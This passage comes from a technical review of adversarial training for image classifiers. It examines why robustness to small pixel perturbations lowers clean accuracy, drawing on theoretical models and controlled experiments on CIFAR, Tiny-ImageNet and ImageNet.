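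An attacker can now change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.062. Subtracting 0.062y from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, and the average then points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.062 is far too small to flip x₁, which is either +1 or −1. Random noise has a very different effect. The last column below gives the accuracy after adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times ε, to every feature.

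| Classifier | Clean | Attacked, ε = 0.062 | Heavy random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weak features' average | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.6% |
| Sign of x₁ | 95% | 95% | 80.7% |

In this model, then, the robust classifier is worse on clean examples and much worse on noisy ones.

A classifier that combines x₁ with the weak features cannot escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for ε ≥ 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

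pδ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, one with 99% at most 19%, and one with 99.9% at most 1.9%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

The proof takes a few lines. Let e_r be the classifier's error rate on clean examples where x₁ is right, and e_w its error rate where x₁ is wrong. Its clean error is p·e_r + (1 − p)·e_w, which is at most δ by assumption. Now attack an example with label +1 whose x₁ is right. Its weak features now follow the distribution for label −1, so nothing distinguishes it from a clean example with label −1 whose x₁ is wrong. The classifier treats the two alike, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its accuracy on attacked examples with a right x₁ is therefore e_w. By the same reasoning, its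 accuracy on attacked examples with a wrong x₁ is e_r. Against this attack its accuracy is

p·e_w + (1 − p)·e_r ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − p)·e_w + p·e_r] ≤ pδ / (1 − p),

where the first step uses p ≥ 0.5. To score above 95%, a classifier has to overrule x₁ when the weak features contradict it, and the attacker can produce that contradiction in every example where x₁ is right.

Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed training in this setting, using a linear soft-margin support vector machine that they assumed learns from the whole distribution, as if from infinite data. When p ≤ 0.975 and η ≥ 4/√d, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy of p. This happens because adversarial training penalizes a linear classifier by ε‖w‖₁. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average margin,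 but the penalty subtracts ε, so when ε ≥ 2η the best weight is zero.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect in linear classifiers trained to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

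In this model, robustness inevitably lowers clean accuracy, whatever the network and however much data it gets. But the model assumes that the only sturdy feature is wrong 5% of the time and that the allowed perturbation is large enough to reverse all the others. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) doubt that this describes photographs. People can hardly see the usual adversarial changes, so they are already accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that people score below neural networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Even where a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may depend on brittle features and lose some accuracy when adversarial training takes those features away.

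### Distances between the classes

If photographs of different classes lie far enough apart, a small change cannot turn one into the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in the ℓ∞ norm for four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dog and bird. The distances in the table are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

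| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds twice the budget, though for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet this is true only after removing a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. For MNIST, this would hold even at the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

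Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that every such distribution has a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at budget r. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Changing the image by up to r changes each distance by at most r, so its own class stays within r and the others stay at least r away. The classifier's scores also change slowly near the data, a property called local Lipschitzness. If the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes held for all such images, r would be 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual budget.

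That condition is hard to check. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns every image that could occur, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. They argue that nearly identical images from different classes must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none, and that high accuracy and robustness should therefore both be possible on these test sets. They also object that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is not r-separated, because x₁ is noisy and the weak features have no upper or lower limit.

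A finite sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would still pass the distance test. With 10,000 weak features, two random examples differ by a lot in at least one of them, which is enough to make their ℓ∞ distance large. Among 50,000 examples, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 4.4 apart, while twice the budget is 0.124. Yet no classifier does well on both clean and attacked examples from this distribution. Separation in a dataset therefore doesn't show whether photographs are like this model. It does guarantee that some rule is both robust and accurate on the images already in the dataset, since a rule could memorize them.

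Nobody can build the classifier in the proof, either, because it needs the distance to every possible image of a class, including images nobody has taken. The closest practical substitute picks the class of the nearest training image, but on a finite dataset this is a different classifier. A new photograph of a cat may be far from every dog in the training set and even farther from every cat, so the substitute would call it a dog. Even when a good classifier exists, a search may not find it. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding an accurate and robust classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one.

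Their own training runs suggest that the problem is generalization, meaning how well accuracy carries over from training images to new ones. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network scored 99.84% on clean training images and an ordinary network scored 100%, a gap of 0.16 points. On clean test images, they scored 83.51% and 93.81%, a gap of 10.30 points. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network still labelled about 93% of the training images correctly, but only 43.51% of the test images. This network was large enough to fit its training data robustly, so lack of capacity does not explain its loss of clean accuracy.

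Yang and colleagues then tried dropout, a standard way to improve generalization that switches off randomly chosen units during training. It reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training from 10.30 to 8.67 points on CIFAR-10, and from 4.17 to 3.61 on SVHN. On SVHN it also reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 5.11 points to −0.14, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images, from 96.8% to 92.9%. Because the remaining 3.61-point loss occurs without a generalization gap, poor generalization alone is unlikely to explain it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic and comes from current training methods. Their theorem supports this for r-separated distributions, but the experiments only make it plausible for CIFAR-10.

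### Too few training images

Even where one classifier is best for both clean and attacked images, learning it well enough to withstand attacks can take more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, show this with two classes drawn from overlapping normal distributions. An example with label y has mean yθ* and standard deviation σ in each of d features. The typical entry of θ* has size 1, and σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so the noise in any one feature can far exceed the signal.

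A single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Multiplying the example by its label gives a noisy copy of θ*, which a linear classifier can use as its weights. On a new example, the errors in the many features largely cancel, but an ℓ∞ attack adds a penalty of ε‖w‖₁, which includes the full absolute value of every noisy weight. Averaging more examples reduces the noise in the weights and so limits the damage an attack can do. Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor, is enough for 99% robust accuracy at budgets up to 0.25. At a fixed budget, this number doubles when the number of features quadruples.

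They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every algorithm has a robust accuracy close to chance (50%). The attacker in the proof uses only what the learner could know. With few examples, the best estimate of θ* is small in every feature. If the estimate is within the budget in every feature, the attacker can subtract it from the examples of one class and add it to those of the other. The training data then provide no information for distinguishing the classes.

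This requirement does not apply to images with only black and white pixels. In a second model, every feature is −1 or +1, and a classifier that first rounds each feature back to −1 or +1 undoes any attack with ε < 1. One example is then enough for both clean and robust accuracy, though linear classifiers still need many for robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues found that a built-in thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

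These theorems are about robust accuracy and do not show that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues show how it can, using a linear problem in which adding correct data makes predictions worse. The target is a noiseless linear function of the inputs, y = x·θ*. There are fewer training examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. This rule represents the tendency of neural network training to find simple solutions.

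Let the true weights be θ* = (1, 0, 1), and let the only training example be (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1), which give the first feature no weight. Now add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and splitting the value equally keeps them smallest, so the fitted weights become (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error on the first weight has halved, but the second weight, previously correct, is now off by 0.5.

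Whether this helps depends on how much each feature varies in the data. If the features vary independently around zero, with variance 1 for the first and 9 for the second, the mean squared error on new examples rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. The learner has reduced its error on the first feature but added a smaller error on the second, which varies much more. If both variances were 1, the mean squared error would have fallen from 1 to 0.5.

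For the general case, Raghunathan and colleagues split the part of θ* that the original data leave undetermined into v, which the extra examples determine, and w, which remains unknown. The reduction in error from the extra examples is

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The first term, the benefit of learning v, is never negative. The second can be, because fitting the extra examples also changes predictions in directions where the data give no guidance. In the example above the two terms are 2.5 and −4, so the error rises by 1.5. Extra examples do no harm if all features are uncorrelated and vary equally, or if the examples together determine every weight. Adding (1, −1, 0), again with target 1, would force the first two weights to their true values of 1 and 0 and bring the error to zero.

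A curve-fitting example is closer to the situation with images. The true function is a staircase, and a smooth curve through a few widely spaced points on it is nearly a straight line, which is a good overall approximation. Adversarial training adds neighbours of each point at the same height, which forces the curve to flatten at every point. Because the curve must also stay smooth, it swings away from the staircase elsewhere and no longer follows the overall trend, even though it matches the flat steps near the points.

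Since the harm comes from directions that the data leave undetermined, it should shrink as the dataset grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the drop in clean accuracy from PGD training shrank as they added training images, and they suggest that it could disappear with infinite data. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier seen the opposite trend. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, mainly on MNIST, and lowered it only once the training set was large enough.

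Both trends may be parts of one curve. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues proved in concurrent work on a simple model that, with a weak attacker, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. With an attacker strong enough to change the true label, the loss remains even with infinite data. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) reports that the loss grows with more data, and is part of a line of work on settings where the best robust classifier differs from the best ordinary one. Whether more photographs would remove the loss therefore depends on which setting photographs resemble, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few to tell.

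Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy in their linear problem. Their method, robust self-training, first trains an ordinary classifier and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. Robust training on all the data then keeps the new classifier close to the ordinary one wherever inputs are common. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, the new classifier's clean error is never higher than the ordinary one's, and its robust error equals its clean error. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images, PGD training with this method reached 91.8% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy, against 87.3% and 45.8% for the wide network of Mądry and colleagues. An ordinary network trained on the same data, including the unlabelled images, reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so robust training still lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points.

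The effect on clean accuracy also depends on how the images are changed. In the same experiments, training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

Adversarial training on very little data can even lower accuracy under the attack it is meant to resist. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) analyses a model in which one feature equals +r/2 or −r/2 and always gives the right label, while the other d − 1 features are pure noise. The attacker may change only the informative feature, and by less than r/2, so the attack never changes the true label. With fewer examples than noise features, a linear classifier can separate the training data using noise alone, because random points in many dimensions lie far apart. The learner picks the linear separator with the widest margin. Training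 against the attack in effect moves every example towards the true boundary along the informative feature. That feature then contributes less to the margin, so the learner puts relatively more weight on the noise.

With noise of variance 1 and a large d, the clean error after training with budget ε is roughly

Φ( −(r/2)(r/2 − ε) / √(d/n) ),

where n is the number of training examples. For d = 1,000, r = 12 and n = 50, it is practically zero after ordinary training, about 0.4% at ε = 4 and about 9% at ε = 5. With 200 examples it would be only about 0.4% at ε = 5. The theorem of Clarysse and colleagues covers clean and attacked accuracy alike, and both get worse as the training budget grows. They explain this by bounding robust error by the sum of clean error and susceptibility, the chance that an attack changes the classifier's answer, much as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically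 Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into natural and boundary error. Adversarial training does lower susceptibility, but clean error rises by more.

Experiments with photographs showed the same reversal. Clarysse and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds while an attacker darkened or brightened the bird. Adversarial training lowered robust accuracy with fewer than 200 training images and raised it with more. Subsets of CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern when the attacker blacked out a two-by-two-pixel patch.

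These results don't carry over directly to multi-step FGSM, because the theorem covers attacks that concentrate on the informative feature, including small changes under the ℓ1 norm, which limits the total size of all changes. Multi-step FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack, which changes every feature at once, and its penalty ε‖w‖₁ is largest for classifiers that spread their weight over many noise features. In this model, training against it should therefore push the learner towards the informative feature and improve clean accuracy. Clarysse and colleagues show that adversarial training is likely to lower clean accuracy when data are scarce and the attack removes the information that defines the class, and that more data can reverse this effect.

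### Features that training has no reason to learn

Linear models leave out how a neural network gradually learns its features. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) studies this process in a model where each class has two features, either of which identifies it. For cars, these might be wheels and headlights. Most images show both, but some show only one. A network that has learned only wheels still mislabels cars that show only headlights, so learning headlights always reduces its clean training error. In the paper's calculation, that error falls to zero.

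In adversarial training, a newly learned second feature comes mixed with small, noise-like weights that an attacker can exploit, and removing them takes a good deal of adversarial training. Until then, an attacker can use the half-learned headlight detector to make the network misclassify cars that it already classified robustly by their wheels. If those losses outweigh the gains on cars that show only headlights, learning the second feature raises the robust training error, so adversarial training does not favour learning it. The network then keeps mislabelling clean images that show only that feature.

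Unlike the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' account, which can never be made robust at the given budget, the second feature here could be made robust if training got past the early stage. A good robust classifier may therefore exist that training fails to reach. The argument suggests that clean accuracy is likely to fall when most images show several features of their class, but that helping training past the early stage might prevent this. It assumes that networks learn distinct features one after another.

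*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) hypothesizes a related reason why networks drop features. The paper studies superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Its theoretical argument concerns models that must reproduce their input features. Each feature that an attack flips adds to the loss, and features that share dimensions also disturb one another, so removing the fragile features is a quick way to lower the adversarial loss.

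Dropping a fragile feature lowers accuracy only if the feature is still informative at test time. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies data with a spurious feature that matches the label in 95% of the training examples but is uninformative in a balanced test set. Earlier work had described a trade-off in which adversarial training makes a classifier more vulnerable to this kind of shift between training and test data. In the 2026 analysis, the effect depends on how well the features separate the classes and how strong the spurious correlation is, and in some regimes adversarial perturbations improve accuracy after the shift.

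Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy after a distribution shift, as an invented example shows. Suppose the background of a photograph matches the label in 95% of training images and 50% of balanced test images, while the animal's shape gives the right label 90% of the time in both. An ordinary classifier that relies on background scores 95% on images like those it trained on and 50% on the balanced set. If small changes can disguise the background but not the shape, adversarial training makes the classifier rely on shape, and it scores 90% on both. Clean accuracy on the original distribution falls by 5 points, and accuracy after the shift rises by 40. If shape is instead right 97% of the time but easy to disguise, and the background is hard to disguise, an ordinary classifier that relies on shape scores 97% on both sets. Adversarial training then makes it rely on the background,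 and it scores 95% on the original distribution and 50% on the balanced set.

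## Controlled experiments on clean images: perturbation size, steps and mixing

Theory predicts a permanent loss of clean accuracy, a loss that more data would eliminate, or no loss at all, depending on the model. Measuring the loss requires experiments. The most informative ones change one training setting and hold the rest fixed, so that any difference in clean accuracy comes from that setting or from chance.

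### Clean accuracy at five budgets

Hou and Liu trained separate networks with PGD at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, where 0 means ordinary training. They used three datasets and two architectures, ResNet-18 and the much wider WideResNet-28-10. Every network trained for 200 epochs with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. Their clean accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset and network | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Clean cost at 8/255 |
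|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.09 | 93.09 | 91.11 | 88.51 | 84.07 | 11.02 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.37 | 94.67 | 93.22 | 90.91 | 86.40 | 8.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.42 | 69.83 | 66.11 | 61.08 | 55.62 | 19.80 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 78.38 | 74.54 | 71.43 | 67.18 | 60.24 | 18.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 60.40 | 60.23 | 58.17 | 55.44 | 51.50 | 8.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 69.84 | 69.08 | 67.50 | 64.43 | 59.82 | 10.02 |

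In every row, clean accuracy falls each time the budget increases, but not in proportion to the increase. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 loses 5.6 points at a budget of 1/255 (one brightness level) and about the same amount between 4/255 and 8/255. On CIFAR-10, it loses 2 points for each of the first two brightness levels and about 1.1 points per level between 4/255 and 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, it loses only 0.17 points at the first level. Hou and Liu give one figure per network, with no spread between runs, so a difference that small could be due to chance, but the losses of 9 to 20 points at 8/255 are far too large for that.

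The number of classes does not explain why the loss of clean accuracy differs between datasets, since Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 but the loss on it is about half as large. Widening the network reduces the loss on the two CIFAR datasets but not on Tiny-ImageNet.

Teymourian and colleagues tested fast training methods on CIFAR-10 with perturbations up to 16/255. With de Jorge and colleagues' noise-based version of FGSM, clean accuracy was 87.40% at 4/255, 79.05% at 8/255, 69.36% at 12/255 and 61.20% at 16/255. It fell steadily, by 2 to 2.4 points per brightness level, without the flattening that Hou and Liu found on CIFAR-10, so the shape of the curve depends on the training recipe as well as the dataset. Two other fast methods kept more of their clean accuracy but had little or no robustness at 16/255. ATAS had 83.89% clean accuracy and 8.86% accuracy under ten-step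 PGD. MultiGrad's clean accuracy rose slightly, from 73.50% at 12/255 to 74.87% at 16/255, but its accuracy under the same attack at 16/255 was zero.

Hou and Liu also attacked every network at every budget with 20 steps of PGD. These are the accuracies of the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
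| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

In 24 of the 30 comparisons across all datasets and architectures, the best network was the one trained at the perturbation budget used in the test. In the other six, the network trained at the next budget up won by at most 1.6 points. On clean images, ordinary training always did best. Kurakin and colleagues similarly found in 2016 that networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value, so they drew a new ε for each training image.

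This pattern seems to support the idea that a mismatch between training and test images lowers accuracy. A network trained for strong attacks does worse on weak attacks than a network trained for them, and clean images are the weakest case. But the effect is much larger in one direction. Training at 8/255 lowers accuracy on clean images by 11 points, while training on clean images lowers accuracy at 8/255 by 43 points, to zero. The network trained at 8/255 is also nearly twice as accurate on clean images as on the kind of image it trained on.

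Only the budget varies within each row of the first table, so the budget causes the loss in these set-ups, but the table does not show how. A larger budget moves the training images further from the clean ones, makes them harder to fit and leaves fewer features that an attack cannot reverse, and each of these could lower clean accuracy. Hou and Liu report accuracy only on test images, so it is unclear whether their networks failed to fit the clean training images or fitted them and generalized poorly, as the CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues did. Some of the loss may also come from the training settings, because the best learning rate or weight decay for ordinary training may not be the best for adversarial training.

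The same paper has a small experiment on text, where adversarial training caused almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. A classifier of news articles scored 94.2% on unaltered text after ordinary training, 94.5% after adversarial training at one of the intermediate budgets, and 93.1% after training against the largest word substitutions tried.

### A network that receives the budget as an input

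Hou and Liu's main proposal is a single network, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), that takes the budget as a second input alongside the image. The budget ε first becomes a list of sines and cosines at random frequencies. A small auxiliary network turns this list into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel, meaning each of the parallel feature maps in a layer. The layer's output h then becomes

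(1 + Γ(ε))·h + B(ε).

All the other weights are the same for every budget, and the additions increase the size of ResNet-18 by 4.6%. During training, the algorithm draws a budget at random, generates an attack within it, and gives the network that budget's value. In the main CIFAR-10 run with ResNet-18, it drew a budget of zero with probability 3/7 and each of the other four budgets with probability 1/7.

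With the correct budget as input, this network scores 93.85% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.16% under PGD at 8/255, but in two different settings. A single setting that achieved both scores would reduce the loss of clean accuracy to 1.24 points and slightly improve robustness. The table of ResNet-18 results shows both settings, in percent, with dashes where the paper has no figure.

| Training and setting | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
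|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 | 31.29 |
| PGD at random budgets, no budget input | 87.59 | 39.21 | – |
| TCN, correct budget each time | 93.85 | 45.16 | 25.28 |
| TCN, always set to 8/255 | 87.44 | 45.16 | 25.28 |
| TCN, always set to 0 | 93.85 | 11.68 | – |

The operator of a classifier usually can't know whether a given image is adversarial. Leaving the network's threat-level setting at 8/255 to be safe gives a clean accuracy of 87.44%, a loss of 7.65 points. If the setting is left at 0, an attack at 8/255 succeeds nearly nine times in ten. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network needs the threat level as an input, and leave the case where it is unknown to future work. A detector could identify attacks and choose the setting automatically, but an attacker could then try to fool the detector too.

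At the fixed setting of 8/255, TCN still beats ordinary PGD training by 3.4 points on clean images. Most or all of that gain may come from the mixture of budgets, because a plain network trained at random budgets does just as well on clean images. TCN's advantage in robustness disappears under AutoAttack, the stronger test. At 8/255 its accuracy is 25.28%, against 31.29% for PGD training at 8/255, and with the WideResNet it is 24.47% against 37.51%. These figures do not fit the paper's claim that TCN matches or surpasses the best specialized network at every budget under all three attacks it used.

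The method also doesn't carry over well to Tiny-ImageNet. Even with the correct budget as input, the ResNet-18 version scores 54.99% on clean images, 5.4 points below ordinary training, and 34.01% under PGD at 8/255, 2.8 points below the specialized network. The WideResNet version comes within 1.4 points of ordinary training on clean images, but scores only 21.82% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the specialized network.

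The experiment suggests that, at least on CIFAR-10, one set of features can serve both purposes with small adjustments. As the budget input rises from 0 to 8/255, the learned scale falls in all 16 layers for which Hou and Liu report it, but by at most 0.036. The conflict seems to arise mainly because the network must give one answer without knowing whether an image is clean or adversarial. This fits the idea that clean and adversarial images are separate domains, which also motivates AdvProp, a method that gives the two kinds of image separate normalization layers. It fits the account of Tsipras and colleagues equally well, since a network can safely use brittle features when its input guarantees that the image is unaltered.

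Hou and Liu also compared the networks' internal responses to clean images. As the training budget increases from 1/255 to 8/255, the distance between the final scores of the separately trained networks and those of the ordinary network grows from 52.5 to 98.8. In the early layers, the distance is large at every budget and does not grow steadily, probably because any two separately trained networks arrange their features differently. Hou and Liu did not include a second ordinary network to measure how much distance this alone produces.

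### Mixing clean and adversarial images

An alternative to reducing the perturbation size is to keep some clean images in training. In an early experiment on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of adversarial images in each batch of 32. They used a single-step attack that pushes an image towards the class the network rates least likely, so the experiment does not directly test multi-step training.

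| Adversarial images per batch | Approximate share of the loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the same attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

The second column is calculated from the weight of 0.3 that Kurakin and colleagues gave each adversarial image in the loss. If they kept that weight throughout, 16 adversarial images out of 32 made up 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the total weight. The first few adversarial images provide most of the robustness to this attack, with no measurable reduction in clean accuracy. Going from half the batch to the whole batch lowers clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and adds almost no robustness. The drops in clean accuracy are small throughout, partly because the attack is weak and partly because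 the randomly drawn budgets were often well below the maximum of 16/255.

Hou and Liu's results allow a similar comparison for multi-step attacks, because they varied how often training used a perturbation budget of zero, which leaves the image clean. On CIFAR-100, raising the share of clean images from one in five to one in two increased ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 64.49% to 68.68%, while accuracy under PGD at 8/255 stayed near 18%. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet gained only 0.7 points on clean images and lost 4.6 under attack. These networks were given the correct budget each time, so the trade-off would probably be worse for an ordinary classifier.

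Kurakin and colleagues also ran a control that helps test whether clean accuracy falls simply because the training images lie some distance from clean ones. If it does, random changes of the same size should do as much harm as adversarial changes. After 90,000 training steps, an ordinary network had 76.8% clean accuracy. A network trained with every pixel value randomly moved up or down by ε had 76.5%, one trained on the least-likely-class attack had 76.3%, and one trained on FGSM had 74.9%. With 50,000 test images, the margin of error on each figure is about 0.4 points, so only the FGSM result differs clearly from the rest. FGSM moves each value as far as the random changes do, but it lowered accuracy by 1.9 points rather than 0.3, so distance in pixels is a poor explanation of the loss. However, label leaking complicates the FGSM result, and the control did not include a multi-step attack.

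The order of the training images matters little for clean accuracy. When Kurakin and colleagues trained on clean images alone for up to the first 40,000 steps, final clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

### One-step and multi-step training under matched conditions

In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training on FGSM images lowered clean accuracy less than training on PGD images. Pan and Yao (2026) find the opposite in *FastAT Benchmark*. They rewrote 21 training methods in one codebase and ran each three times for 100 epochs, with the same optimizer and image augmentation and no extra data. All methods used ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet. From each run, they kept the version of the network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on a held-out validation set. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack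 accuracy, in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 / 37.28 | 39.50 / 16.62 | 39.99 / 14.87 | 33 min |
| FGSM with stronger noise | 78.59 / 47.77 | 53.22 / 24.86 | 47.50 / 18.79 | 32 min |
| LIET (one-step) | 80.68 / 49.99 | 50.47 / 26.64 | 44.80 / 19.88 | 43 min |
| PGD | 85.35 / 44.33 | 59.11 / 21.44 | 51.37 / 17.04 | 116 min |
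| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 / 50.49 | 57.62 / 26.90 | 48.07 / 19.77 | 117 min |

The poor clean accuracy of plain FGSM is probably due to Pan and Yao choosing networks by their accuracy under PGD. This selects a version from before catastrophic overfitting sets in, when the network may still be half-trained. The FGSM networks of Mądry and colleagues, which had no accuracy under PGD, did much better on clean images. The ranking of methods by clean accuracy can therefore depend on when training stops.

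Weight averaging, which tests a running average of the weights from training, lowers PGD's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 points and raises its AutoAttack accuracy by 6. The drop in clean accuracy is larger than many of the differences between methods. Pan and Yao write that they apply averaging to every method, but they list PGD both with and without it. The averaged version is therefore probably the fairer comparison for the one-step methods.

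In that comparison, LIET, which counters catastrophic overfitting by removing label information during training, comes within half a point of PGD's accuracy under AutoAttack on all three datasets and takes well under half the time. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or exceed the robustness of PGD training with much less compute. But LIET's accuracy on clean images is lower than PGD's by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 7.2 on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, so some of the saving in compute seems to come from giving up clean accuracy.

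Pan and Yao also describe a pronounced trade-off in which the methods with the highest clean accuracy are among the least robust. That holds on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, GAT, a one-step method with an added regularizing term, has practically the same clean accuracy as plain PGD (85.10%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack (49.15%) is nearly five points higher, so methods with equal clean accuracy can differ a good deal in robustness.

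The benchmark includes no ordinarily trained network, so it compares kinds of adversarial training but doesn't measure how much accuracy on clean images each one loses. The paper also omits the perturbation size and the number of PGD steps used in training, so its figures are hard to compare with others. On Tiny-ImageNet, its PGD network and Hou and Liu's have nearly the same clean accuracy, 51.37% and 51.50%, but their accuracies under 20-step PGD are 22.90% and 36.76%. Different perturbation sizes or a weaker attack in one of the papers could explain this gap, and Hou and Liu give no AutoAttack results for this dataset.

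### More steps at the same budget

A longer search finds worse changes to an image, so one might expect extra steps to lower clean accuracy even when the budget stays the same. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) varied the number of PGD steps in training and tested each network with 20 steps:

| Steps in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
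| Clean accuracy | 92.9% | 90.9% | 87.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 23.7% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 43.3% | 47.9% | 48.1% | 48.3% |

Clean accuracy drops by more than 9 points over the first five steps and then barely changes, probably because short searches don't use the whole perturbation budget. With steps of 2/255, the size Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, one step changes each value by at most 2/255, so it takes four to reach the limit of 8/255. Until then, adding steps works much like raising the budget, which fits with accuracy leveling off at about five steps.

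De Jorge and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which every training attack could reach the edge of the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they compared their own one-step method with PGD training that used either two steps of ε/2 or ten steps of 2/255. They describe the clean accuracies as comparable. Ten-step training was more robust than the one-step methods, by a margin that grew with the budget, while two-step training still suffered catastrophic overfitting at the largest budgets. This suggests that adding steps within a given budget mostly improves robustness and reduces clean accuracy only slightly, provided that the shorter attack already covers the budget.

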